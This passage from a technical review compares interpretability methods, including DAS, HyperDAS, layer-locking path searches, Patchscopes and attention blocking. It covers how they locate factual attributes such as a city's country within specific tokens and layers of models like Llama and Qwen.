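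With Wikipedia sentences as source prompts, accuracy was generally lower, and the whole-vector swap stayed around or below 50% at both tokens. DAS found a meaningful signal in the middle layers at the last entity token. This fits the fact that the vector at the name doesn't depend on what comes after it, whereas the model has little use for Tokyo's country at the final token of a sentence that merely mentions Tokyo.

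An experimenter who uses only questions as source prompts could therefore favour the final prompt token for reasons that have little to do with the entity. MIB's overall scores average over both kinds of source prompt and use whichever token did better at each layer. They show that a subspace at one of the two tokens can partly isolate the country, but they don't show how much the last entity token contributes.

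### Gains from non-linear training

DAS looks for a flat subspace, which a rotation can line up with a few coordinates, but the model might encode a country in a more complicated way. The 2025 shared task of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to improve on MIB's results. One team entered the part that covers RAVEL with two extensions of DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes both.

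The more flexible method passes the activations x through a small two-layer network during training:

h = GeLU(W₁x), then x̂ = tanh(W₂h)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and GeLU and tanh are non-linear functions. The simpler method, called the orthogonal projection, uses only the tanh. Both were tested on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
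| Orthogonal projection with tanh | 89 | 79 | 79 |
| Two-layer network | 89 | 78 | 79 |

The country score rose the most, by 15 points over DAS. Both entries extend the official DAS baseline and change how it trains its features, so the gain suggests that part of DAS's low country score came from the method. The two-layer network did no better than the tanh alone, so the extra flexibility was unnecessary here.

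Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find variables that the model doesn't use. But the tanh did not raise scores everywhere. For the carry in two-digit addition, the orthogonal projection and DAS both reached 65% in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Patching the rest of the name

Better training can't recover information that is absent from the site, so the obvious next test on RAVEL is to swap a subspace at "Vie" and "nna" together, or at "nna" over several layers. RAVEL doesn't automatically reward wider patches, as some tests can. Replacing the whole vectors of every name token before the first layer would push Cause towards 1 but Iso towards 0, so Disentangle would stay near 0.5. To score higher, a wider site must still separate the attributes.

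Swapping whole vectors would still be a useful first step. An experimenter could compare Cause for the last token with Cause for the entire name at each layer. If both swaps gave laureates the source's birth year equally often, leaving out the earlier name tokens could not explain the low scores. If only the full-name swap transferred the birth year, some of the necessary information would lie outside the last token. The comparison would work best in early layers, before attention copies much of the name to later positions.

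Some later work, such as *SAEBench* (2025), still patches only the final token of a multi-token name. *SAEBench* is a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into many rarely active features. Its reference method trains multi-task DAS jointly with a mask that selects features, and it reached a Disentangle score of 0.87. The set-up differs too much for a direct comparison with the 60.1% in Llama2-7B, but the score shows that one token can be enough with a well-chosen method and set of attributes.

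Other researchers have widened the site. *HyperDAS* (2025) trains a second network to choose the token, because the entity's information isn't always at the last one. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) extends DAS and multi-task DAS to several layers at once. It adapts RAVEL's code to ontologies, which are formal systems for classifying concepts, so its results don't show how much a wider site would help with RAVEL's cities or laureates.

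## Letting a trained network choose the tokens

Most studies patch the last entity token because the experimenter assumes it holds the relevant information. *HyperDAS* instead trains a second network to pick the tokens, though the experimenter still chooses the layer. This network takes a description such as "the country of a city", selects which tokens to swap between the base and source prompts, and builds a subspace for the swap.

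### From a description to a swap

The second network is an eight-layer transformer that acts as a hypernetwork, meaning its output sets the parameters of another computation. As it processes the description, it also uses the target model's vectors for both prompts, at every layer. It produces a single vector e, which combines the concept with information about the two prompts.

HyperDAS uses e to score every pair of one base token and one source token, based on the target model's vectors for those tokens at the chosen layer. Each base token also gets a score for staying as it is. For each base token b, the scores become weights G that add up to 1, and the weights define an average:

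h_mix(b) = G(b, keep) h_base(b) + Σ G(b, c) h_source(c)

The sum runs over all source tokens c. HyperDAS then builds the subspace:

R = R′(I − 2vvᵀ / vᵀv)

R′ is a matrix of directions that all concepts share, and v is a vector that a small network computes from e. Multiplying by the bracket reflects the directions in R′, which keeps them at right angles to one another. The last step is an ordinary subspace swap along the rows of R, with h_mix(b) as the source vector. The main experiments use Llama3-8B as the target model. Its vectors have 4,096 entries, and R has 128 rows.

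### Choosing pairs of tokens

Take "Vienna is in" as the base prompt and "I love Paris" as the source prompt. With invented numbers, the weights for the country might look like this:

| Base token | I | love | Paris | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vie | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| nna | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| is | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| in | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

During training, HyperDAS uses these weights unchanged, because gradient descent needs choices that can change gradually. "nna" receives mostly the vector at "Paris", but "Vie" and "is" receive some of it too.

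At test time, HyperDAS keeps a pair only if its weight is the highest in both its row and its column. Only the pair "nna" and "Paris" qualifies here. HyperDAS sets its weight to 1 and leaves the other base tokens unchanged.

A source token can therefore replace at most one base token. HyperDAS can't copy the single vector at "Paris" to both pieces of "Vienna", but it could replace both pieces if the source prompt named Lisbon, split into "Lis" and "bon".

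### The sparsity penalty and the mask

A network that does well with soft weights may fail once its choices become one-to-one. To discourage this, the training loss includes a sparsity penalty. HyperDAS adds up the weights in each source token's column, keeps totals above 1, sets lower totals to 0, and averages the results over the source tokens. In the table, the "Paris" column adds up to 1.35 and the other two stay below 1, so the penalty is 1.35/3, or 0.45. The penalty's strength rises from 0 to 1.5 during the second half of training.

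*HyperDAS* compared three strengths of this penalty on occupations. With soft weights, all three versions reached a Disentangle score of about 94% but chose very different sites. Without the penalty, HyperDAS copied the last entity token's vector to most of the base tokens. When the penalty was too strong, HyperDAS gave each base token a blend of all the source vectors, and it failed entirely when it was restricted to one-to-one pairs in testing.

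The formula allows such blends. If all 16 weights in the table were 0.25, each source column would add up to 1, and the penalty would be 0. The penalty stops many base tokens from using the same source token, but it doesn't limit each base token to a single source token.

The team also had to keep the hypernetwork from learning a shortcut. Suppose the description asks for the latitude, but the base prompt asks for Vienna's country. The correct answer after the swap is still "Austria". If the hypernetwork can see the word "country", it can learn to do nothing whenever the question and the description differ. Iso would then be high even if the subspace mixed latitude with country.

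HyperDAS therefore hides every base token from the attribute's name onward. Earlier tokens can't reveal the hidden words, because information in Llama moves only from left to right. Opening words such as "People in" might still hint at a question about language.

HyperDAS also can't intervene at the hidden tokens. In "Vienna is in the country of", that rules out "country" and "of", so the search never includes the final prompt token.

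### Results on Llama3-8B

The table gives Cause and Iso as percentages for each entity type. Multi-task DAS always patches the last entity token. The symmetric version of HyperDAS is trained to choose corresponding tokens in the two prompts.

| Entity type | Multi-task DAS | HyperDAS | Symmetric HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 76.9 / 90.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 59.2 / 88.4 |
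| Occupation | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 | 47.1 / 89.1 |
| Physical object | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 | 94.8 / 97.5 |
| Verb | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 42.3 / 82.9 |
| Average Disentangle | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

HyperDAS beats multi-task DAS by 8.7 points on average, and almost four-fifths of this gain comes from cities and verbs. These scores come from training a separate HyperDAS for each entity type. A single one trained on all five types averaged 80.7.

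The test prompts were new, but most of the names in them also appeared in the training data, including all 928 laureates. Part of HyperDAS's advantage could therefore come from learning about individual names, since it is a much larger network than a DAS rotation and adapts its subspace to each pair of prompts. It also needed about 2.4 times as much computation per epoch on the country attribute.

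### Which tokens HyperDAS chose

HyperDAS selected more than one token in 53% of cases. For cities, the team examined the highest-weighted pair of tokens, one from the source prompt and one from the base prompt, at layers 7, 15 and 29 of the model's 32. The source token was consistently part of the city's name at all three layers. The base token varied by layer. It was mostly part of the name at layer 15, and both methods scored best around that layer.

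At layer 7, the tokens chosen in the base prompt were erratic and included the marker that opens every prompt. That marker comes before the name, so in a normal run its vector can't contain information about the city. If a patch there changes the answer, it's because later positions pick up the inserted information, not because the model normally stores information about the city there.

At layer 29, HyperDAS often chose punctuation, such as braces, in prompts formatted as database records. The team notes that nobody had previously known such tokens to store attributes. This fits evidence that information about a name can move to the punctuation after it. But HyperDAS selected these tokens as places to insert information, which doesn't show that they held the attribute beforehand. The mask had also removed the final prompt token, where a late patch should work best.

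### Reading from one token and writing to another

For three-token city names, HyperDAS took the replacement vector from the last entity token in at least 95% of source prompts. It most often wrote that vector at the second-last entity token in the base prompt. For example, if "Bucharest" is split into "Bu", "cha" and "rest", a swap from Vienna would typically take the vector at "nna" and write it at "cha".

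This makes sense for the source prompt, because the last token is the first position with access to the whole name. It is stranger for the base prompt, because in a normal run "cha" has no access to "rest" and the model can at most predict the full name there. The patch gives that position information about a complete name, which "rest" and later tokens can then use.

One possible advantage is that the original vector at "rest" stays in place, so later tokens could still get Bucharest's other attributes from it while getting the new country from "cha". This might help explain the high Iso score, but the team didn't test it.

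The HyperDAS team built the symmetric version because it expected a concept's location to be the same for reading and for writing. To score a pair, HyperDAS concatenates the base and source vectors. The symmetric version randomly reverses their order during training, so the scores can't depend on which prompt a vector came from. On three-token city names, the symmetric version favoured the last entity token in both prompts.

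Mismatched positions can also arise by accident. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that the code for CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, passed the base and source positions in the wrong order, which affected 19 of its 29 tasks. After they corrected the error, some simpler methods improved until they nearly matched whole-vector patching on those tasks. Comparisons between methods can therefore depend on whether the reading and writing positions match.

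### Was the last entity token missing something?

HyperDAS differs from multi-task DAS both in how it chooses the token to patch and in how it builds the subspace. Either change could explain its higher score, so the comparison doesn't establish that multi-task DAS was patching the wrong token.

On cities, most of HyperDAS's gain over multi-task DAS seems possible without moving to a different token. The symmetric version favoured the last entity token, as multi-task DAS does, but scored 83.9% on Disentangle, compared with 66.9% for multi-task DAS and 82.4% for standard HyperDAS. However, the symmetric version could still select additional tokens, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of token choice.

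On laureates, HyperDAS transferred the target attribute slightly less often than multi-task DAS did (55.4% of the time compared with 56.0%), though laureates should have benefited most if the last token was missing part of a long name. Its small gain on laureates came from changing other attributes less often, as did its gain on occupations.

The strongest evidence for choosing tokens other than the last comes from verbs, where the Cause score rose from 74.3% to 93.0%. But if Llama3-8B resembles Llama2-7B, a verb's last token already encodes its past tense, and the difficulty is isolating it.

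On verbs, multi-task DAS reached a Cause score of 74.3% at the last token, well above the symmetric version's 42.3%, so the symmetric version's failure doesn't show that the last token is a bad site either. Training problems are a more likely explanation, especially since a single symmetric HyperDAS trained on all entity types averaged only 54.8, close to the score with no intervention. Without verbs, the symmetric version averages 80.5, compared with 81.8 for standard HyperDAS and 75.6 for multi-task DAS.

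The team removed parts of HyperDAS to see what mattered, using cities:

| Version | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HyperDAS | 70.8 | 93.9 | 82.4 |
| Hypernetwork can't attend to the two prompts | 68.2 | 83.9 | 76.1 |
| Whole vectors instead of a subspace | 0.8 | 97.4 | 49.1 |
| A stored vector for each concept instead of the hypernetwork | 15.1 | 46.9 | 31.0 |

None of these versions holds the tokens fixed while leaving everything else unchanged. The second row shows that adapting to individual prompts adds about six points. The third shows that token selection can't separate attributes without a subspace, because HyperDAS learned to change almost nothing when it didn't have one.

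The algebra gives one reason to think the choice of tokens might matter after all. A reflection along v leaves every direction perpendicular to v unchanged, so each concept's subspace shares at least 127 of its 128 dimensions with the common starting subspace, and any two concepts share at least 126. Swapping the latitude is therefore almost the same operation as swapping the country at the same pair of tokens. Either the few remaining directions determine which attribute changes, or HyperDAS also uses different tokens for different attributes. The published token counts pool all the city attributes, so they don't show which is true.

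Two more runs would help separate the causes. One would keep the hypernetwork's subspace but fix the intervention at the last entity token. The other would train multi-task DAS at the tokens HyperDAS selected.

### Separating the site from the method

Later work has mostly addressed other parts of the problem. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) simplified HyperDAS into a method for controlling a model's output. They dropped token selection and added the same kind of learned vector at every position, but they suggest that more targeted sites could reduce unwanted side effects.

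In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) search for the site before training any subspace. They swap activations at each candidate site, record how the output changes, and compute how it should change if the hypothesis is right. They then use a matching procedure called optimal transport to assign each variable to the sites whose measured effects best fit the predicted ones. DAS can then train a subspace at only the chosen sites.

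They tested the choice of position on a small recurrent network that adds two four-bit numbers, reading one pair of bits at a time. The search picked the correct step for each carry, and DAS trained there was as accurate as DAS trained at every step (99.1%). In Gemma-2-2B, on multiple-choice questions about colours, the guided version reached 87.5% in 25 minutes, while the full search reached 89.6% in 510 minutes. Both versions use DAS, so the comparison isolates the effect of the search. However, the language-model test covered only the final prompt token, so the search selected layers, not tokens.

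The same experiments also show how much the method can matter at a given site. Chang and colleagues list the chosen layers for one of their five runs. In that run, DAS and a simpler method using PCA directions chose the same layers: layer 17 for the position of the correct option and layer 24 for the answer's letter. Over all five runs, DAS averaged 88.1% for position and PCA 76.4%, but PCA did better for the letter, with 95.8% to DAS's 86.9%.

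*Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* varies the number of intervention layers while keeping the token, the method and the total number of directions the same. The task is to change the type Qwen3-8B assigns to an entity, for example from city to country, without changing the entity's other attributes. DAS had a Disentangle score of 58.4% with 1,024 directions at the best single layer, and 66.0% with 256 directions at each of four consecutive layers.

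Iso rose from 57.9% to 77.2%, while Cause fell from 58.9% to 54.8%. The additional layers therefore made the swap more selective but didn't supply missing information about the entity's type. On a second task, about which category a concept belongs to, DAS improved by only 1.8 points. The experimenters compared fixed windows of layers and did not train a network to select them.

Differences in training can also make a method or site look better than it is. Muratore and Mathis kept the benchmark's token positions and subspace sizes, but they took the training labels from the model and paired the prompts at random. Their method scored higher than the published DAS results on several multiple-choice tasks, but those DAS runs had used only the benchmark's own prompt pairs and fewer training updates. When both methods had the same data and amount of training, they performed about equally. HyperDAS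 and multi-task DAS would need a similar comparison.

As a control that requires no training, Tanyel and Ayvaz swap the whole vector at the site where a learned method intervened. In one example, they patched the verb of a movie review at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Replacing the whole vector had 9% of the effect on the answer that changing the entire prompt had, while replacing a single direction found by DAS had 86%. Across six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than replacing the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 sites.

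When Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained the direction to match the whole vector's effect, most of the excess disappeared. The excess had come largely from a training objective that rewards bigger changes, not from the site.

The control for HyperDAS would swap whole vectors at the token pairs its trained selector chose, then compare Cause scores. Comparing Iso scores wouldn't be fair, because a whole-vector swap is meant to change every attribute. The whole-vector version in the HyperDAS paper's table doesn't provide this control, because it trained a new selector, which learned to leave the answers unchanged.

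## Which layers a fact needs in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3

HyperDAS searches for the right tokens, but the experimenter chooses the layer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) instead always patched every token of the entity's name and searched for the layers that must process those tokens before the model can answer.

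They tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36, each on 2,000 prompts that it completes correctly. Their main example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". Most of the prompts, like this one, put the relation before the name, so the vectors at "Merkel" can depend on which fact the model needs, unlike the vector at "nna" in the Vienna prompt.

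### Lock and isolate

The first operation, lock, stops the processing of the name after a chosen layer. It copies the name's vectors after layer ℓ into every later layer:

h(ℓ + k, name) ← h(ℓ, name) for every k > 0

The model processes the other tokens as usual. "Is" can still attend to the name at every layer, but after layer ℓ the name's vectors stay the same. If the model still answers "German", the name needed no processing beyond layer ℓ. Hochman and colleagues first lock the name at its initial vectors, then move up one layer at a time and stop at the first layer where locking preserves the answer. In their example, this is layer 9.

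The second operation, isolate, tests which of the layers up to that point the model can do without. It needs a source prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which gives "English". The two names must be of the same type, have the same number of tokens and stand at the same positions. The experimenter sends Merkel's vectors through a few chosen layers and gives the layers in between Gates's activations. With layers 4 and 8 chosen, the name's positions receive the following:

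| Layer | Input at the name's tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Gates's activations |
| 4 | Merkel's initial vectors |
| 5 to 7 | Gates's activations |
| 8 | The output of layer 4 |
| 9 onward | The previous layer's output, as usual |

If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need Merkel's vectors at the name in layers 0 to 3 and 5 to 7. Those layers hold Gates's activations instead, so "is" can't pick up information about Merkel from them.

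### Searching for a path

The search greedily skips as many layers as it can at each step. In the example, feeding Merkel's initial vectors straight into layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but feeding them into layer 4 preserves "German". The search therefore keeps layer 4 and looks for the furthest layer that can use layer 4's output, which is layer 8. It stops when it reaches layer 9 or when locking the name at the latest chosen layer gives the right answer. Every jump must preserve the answer both when the name is processed normally afterwards and when it is locked from layer 9.

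Hochman and colleagues call the result a minimal attribute-computation path, a sequence of layers from which none can be removed without losing the answer. It may not be the shortest such sequence. The search also tests only one jump at a time, so it would miss a shorter path that fails after one jump but recovers after the next.

To look for backups, they ran the search again without the upper limit, so a path could end after layer 9. The results of this second search appear in the table as alternative paths.

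| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Main path: average last layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main path: average length | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Alternative path: average last layer | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Alternative path: average length | 9.47 | 10.47 |

Layer numbers start at 0, and path lengths count the initial vectors as a step. On average, the main paths therefore use 4.9 of the first 5.6 layers in Llama and 7.0 of the first 9.0 in Qwen. "Non-contiguous" describes Qwen much better than Llama, where two-thirds of the main paths skip no layers.

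### What the layers on a path do

The vast majority of paths need at least two layers, so a single layer rarely turns the name's initial vectors into ones that produce the answer. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the models store each fact across several layers, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Nearly all the names have several tokens, and Llama 2 7B takes until about layer 5 to assemble words of three or four tokens. If Llama 3.1 is similar, some of the layers on a path may be combining "Angela" with "Merkel", and perhaps only one layer looks up the language. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that a layer on the path might only prepare the vectors for retrieval or convert the result into a usable form. Repeating the experiment with one-token names would help separate these jobs.

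Locking shows that the name needs no further processing, but the vectors at the end of a path may not contain "German". All the layers still run at "is" and could look up the language there.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, found this kind of lookup for newly learned facts. They trained four models on made-up facts about who starred in which film with whom, then ran each original model with the trained weights swapped in at chosen tokens, across all layers. Swapping them in at both the first actor's name and the final prompt token nearly restored the trained model's performance, while swapping them in at every other token restored almost nothing.

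For several models and sentence templates, swapping weights at only one of the two places was enough for good performance. When the final token was enough, the weights that processed the name had never been trained on the fact, so the model must have retrieved it at the final token. Retrieval at the final token was much stronger in the Llama 3 and Gemma models than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Nief and colleagues swap weights instead of activations because an activation patch also overwrites everything that earlier layers contributed, so it can't show whether a component retrieves a fact or passes it on.

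Some evidence suggests that the paths depend on the fact as well as the name. The set of layers needed varied by relation, and in some cases a broad attribute such as the continent needed fewer layers than a specific one such as a company's headquarters. But the order of the relations differed between Llama and Qwen, and different relations involve different kinds of entity.

### Other evidence for early layers at the name

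Other experiments also suggest that much of the processing at the name happens in early layers and is spread over more than one. When Choe and colleagues zeroed five consecutive MLP outputs at the last entity token of Llama 3.1 8B, the early layers mattered most. Morand and colleagues zeroed one attention or MLP block at a time and measured how far the vector at a name's last token moved. Zeroing any single block outside the first layer had no effect, and they found no clear point at which the representation was complete. But zeroing one block at a time could have missed layers that compensate for each other.

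*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped single layers in Llama 3.1 70B on mathematical word problems. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the prediction at the current token but had little effect on predictions at later tokens. This is consistent with later tokens depending mostly on what the early layers produce.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, patched several early layers together in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. One of these models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, correctly answered 23% of factual questions about entities in pictures, while the text model correctly answered 41% when given the entity's name. The researchers copied the text model's early MLP outputs at the name's tokens into three vision-language models, on questions that only the text model had answered correctly. This recovered 35%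 of the lost answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions, so nearly half of the gain didn't depend on finding a good position. They had chosen the position by estimating where the patch would most favour the text model's answer, which gives their method an advantage over random placement.

### Injecting the finished representation

Locking the name at the end of the main path preserves the answer. To test whether the vectors at that layer hold everything the model needs, Hochman and colleagues put Merkel's finished vectors into all later layers but gave every earlier layer Gates's activations. The second row of the table shows how often this failed, and the other rows give three related tests. All the figures are for main paths.

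| Vectors at the name's tokens | Wrong answers, Llama | Wrong answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Merkel's along the path, then Gates's in all later layers | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Gates's up to the end of the path, then Merkel's finished vectors | 44.5% | 56.05% |
| Merkel's finished vectors at the path's layers and all later ones, Gates's elsewhere | 34.45% | 53.2% |
| Merkel's finished vectors at every layer | 37.0% | 62.65% |

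The model needs the finished vectors, since replacing them with Gates's almost always stops it from giving the right answer. But in about half of the cases they aren't enough on their own. The lock test worked partly because "is" could also draw on Merkel's earlier states, which the injection replaces with Gates's.

Another possible explanation is that Gates's activations outweigh Merkel's, but the last row suggests that this isn't the main cause. That test used nothing from Gates, yet the failure rate fell only to 37.0% in Llama and rose in Qwen. The test is imperfect, though, because the first layers don't normally receive finished vectors and may not process them properly.

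Hochman and colleagues also tested which layers on a path later tokens need to read from. They gave one layer Gates's vectors as input but restored its output at the name to what the path had produced. This left processing at the name unchanged in subsequent layers, but any later token that attended to the name at that layer read information from Gates's vectors. The model lost the answer when this was done at one or more layers in 50.1% of main paths in Llama and 63.8% in Qwen. These paths were also longer, with 7.4 steps in Llama compared with 4.4 for the rest.

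In about 15% of paths, later tokens needed to read the correct name at layer 0. Hochman and colleagues found this surprising, because no layer had yet processed the name and the vectors contained little besides the identity of each token. Later tokens may therefore be reading parts of the name itself, such as "Angela".

An ordinary single-layer patch has the same weakness, since information about Gates can already have reached "is" in the layers below the patch. But the 44.5% isn't the failure rate of ordinary patching, because ordinary patching lets later layers continue to process the patched vectors, and none of the four tests in the table does.

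In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) applied ordinary patches to the entity's token in Llama-3-8B and three other models, on prompts such as "The capital of France is". When the patch was in an early or middle layer, the model gave the source prompt's answer 90–100% of the time. Success is nearly guaranteed in the very first layers, because a patch there amounts to changing the word before much information from it has reached other tokens. The middle layers are better evidence that later tokens can often do without the entity's earlier states. Agarwal used only 83 pairs of prompts, with simple tasks that included plurals and past tenses. The missing experiment is an ordinary patch at the last layer of each path, on the same 2,000 prompts that Hochman and colleagues used.

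### When later tokens read the name

The name's vectors can be finished in early layers even though the model reads them in late ones. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B on prompts that state a name and then ask for it. They arranged three runs so that the final prompt token could read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. Windows in the first half of the model never produced the name, but windows in the second half did, and the best 12-layer windows came close to full recovery. This helps explain why overwriting the finished vectors in later layers is so damaging.

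Other tokens use the name in earlier layers. He and colleagues stopped the words between the name and the answer from attending to the name, but still let the final token attend to it. Almost half the time, the model gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". On some prompts it often named the wrong person or nobody at all. For two kinds of prompt, they then restored the blocked attention two layers at a time, and restoring it in layers 5 and 6 was the most effective overall. This task involves copying a name from the prompt rather than recalling a stored fact, but here too, later tokens needed early states of the entity.

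*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) gives a starker example from prompts that contain a rule. Changing one word of the rule reversed the model's conclusion. Patching in what the model had stored at later tokens transferred the reversed conclusion completely, but patching only the changed word did not transfer it at all.

### Recovering the name with Patchscopes

If early layers assemble the name, it should be possible to see the whole name at its last token before the model retrieves the fact. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, developed a way to check this by having a model describe one of its own vectors. They patch the vector into a prompt with a few examples, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", which ends in a placeholder, "x". The patched vector replaces the one at "x", and the model continues with a description. For "Diana, Princess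 of Wales", the descriptions from Vicuna 13B, a model based on Llama, changed from layer to layer:

| Layer | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles |

The description generated from the last token is at first only of Wales, then of the title, and finally of the person. Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the test on 200 popular and 200 obscure entities. The descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then slowly less similar, possibly because the placeholder's own vectors interfered. Descriptions of obscure entities were much less accurate.

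Hochman and colleagues applied the same test to names that span several tokens. They took the last token's vector from each layer on a path, patched it into every layer of the description prompt, and counted the path as a success if any combination of layers produced the full name. This happened for only 12.9% of main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. They conclude that a model often retrieves a fact without first forming a representation from which Patchscopes can recover the name.

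The result doesn't show that the models answer without identifying the entity. The paths include all the name's tokens, while the Patchscopes test uses only the last one, so "Angela" may contribute from its own position. Patchscopes may also miss names that the vector does contain. Morand and colleagues recovered far more names from other models with a trained prompt vector, but they used middle layers, and most of the main paths end before those. Patchscopes can also produce details that the patched vector didn't contain, because the layers after the patch can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out.

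### Whether the model uses the alternative paths

The alternative paths show that deeper layers can do much of what the layers on the main paths do. In Llama, the alternative paths skip 6.46 layers on average, compared with 0.7 for the main paths. The 80.1% and 82.7% include any path that differs from the main one, but the alternatives mostly use different, deeper layers. Hochman and colleagues also joined the start of a main path to the end of an alternative one. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen, so different sequences of layers can sometimes replace one another.

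These deeper paths depend even more on the name's earlier states. Injecting only their finished vectors into later layers failed in 76.6% of cases in Llama and 76.85% in Qwen.

The exact layers on an alternative path also depend partly on what the search procedure gives the skipped layers. In a second version of the search, Hochman and colleagues gave the skipped layers vectors from the preceding layer on the path instead of Gates's activations. The average length of the main paths hardly changed, from 5.91 to 5.88 in Llama. The alternative paths also stayed about the same length, but their average last layer rose from 13.93 to 17.73 in Llama and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues suggest that conflicting activations force the model to compute the attribute earlier.

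The search is greedy and used only two upper limits, so it probably missed many working paths, and Hochman and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound on redundancy. But finding a path that works doesn't show that the model uses it. In a normal run of Llama, the name's vectors are ready by layer 4.61 on average, and later layers receive those vectors. The search instead sends later layers the raw initial vectors. Hochman and colleagues accept that the deeper paths may be remnants of training that the model doesn't normally use.

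*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) searched for sequences of whole layers that produce the right answer, skipping or repeating layers where needed. Many inputs needed fewer layers than the normal run uses, which agrees with Hochman and colleagues. But 34.0% of the inputs that the model answered wrongly in its normal run also had a shorter sequence that gave the right answer. Those sequences can't be how the model processed the inputs in that run.

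Two working paths may also be the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, searching with different inputs produced circuits that differed in structure but had interchangeable functions. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that two circuits with little overlap can both preserve a model's accuracy if their contributions to the output match closely enough. The proof assumes that these matching sets of connections exist, so it shows how redundancy could arise but not how common it is.

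Researchers could test whether the deeper layers act as a backup by disrupting the main path's layers, without rerouting the name's initial vectors, and checking whether the deeper layers then contribute more to the answer.

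## Blocking attention between positions and patching the final token

A patch at "nna" changes the vector stored there. A researcher can also leave that vector unchanged and block a later token from attending to it, so that the intervention is on the connection between the two positions. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used this technique to find the layers at which information about a fact's subject and its relation reaches the final prompt token.

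### Stopping the final token from reading the name

An attention head converts its score s for each token, the match between key and query, into weights that add up to 1:

w(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σ exp(s(c′))

To stop "of" from attending to "nna" in a layer, Geva and colleagues set the score s to minus infinity in every head of that layer, which makes the weight exactly 0. The remaining weights still add up to 1, so they increase. If a head had put 60% of its attention on "nna", 30% on "country" and 10% on "of", it puts 75% on "country" and 25% on "of" after the block. Blocking therefore removes the head's input from "nna" and amplifies its other inputs, and either change could lower the probability of the right answer.

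Blocking attention at only one layer can miss information that passes between tokens at other layers, so Geva and colleagues blocked it across nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly and measured the relative drop in the answer's probability. Unlike causal tracing, this method tests necessity, in this case whether the answer depends on a transfer of information between tokens.

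Blocking the subject's tokens lowered the probability by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the relation words (here, every token outside the subject) lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. Blocking the relation words at only one layer of GPT-2 XL hardly changed the probability. The relation probably reaches the final token over several layers, so a single-layer test would have missed its effect.

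Blocking the first token of a prompt lowers the probability substantially whatever that token is, so part of these falls has nothing to do with facts. When Geva and colleagues left the first token readable, the largest fall from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, blocking the relation words around layers 5 to 20 then lowered the probability by less than 5%, compared with about 20% before. Both peaks remained, so the finding about the order of the two transfers still held. But when a prompt starts with the subject, as in "Vienna is in the country of", this control leaves part of the name ("Vie") readable. If the name were a single token, all of it would be readable and the control would be useless.

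Blocking attention also provides some of the best evidence for patching the last entity token. In GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues let the final prompt token read only one token of the name. The model usually kept its prediction if that was the name's last token, but the prediction's probability typically fell by 50–100% if it was the first or second-last. This experiment tests only what the final prompt token reads directly. The tokens in between could still read the name's earlier tokens and pass information on, which would fit Hochman and colleagues' finding that later tokens often need the name's earlier states.

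### Three stages of recall

Geva and colleagues infer that the model recalls a fact in three stages. First, early MLP blocks add many facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Second, information about the relation moves to the final prompt token. Third, attention heads at the final token use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector.

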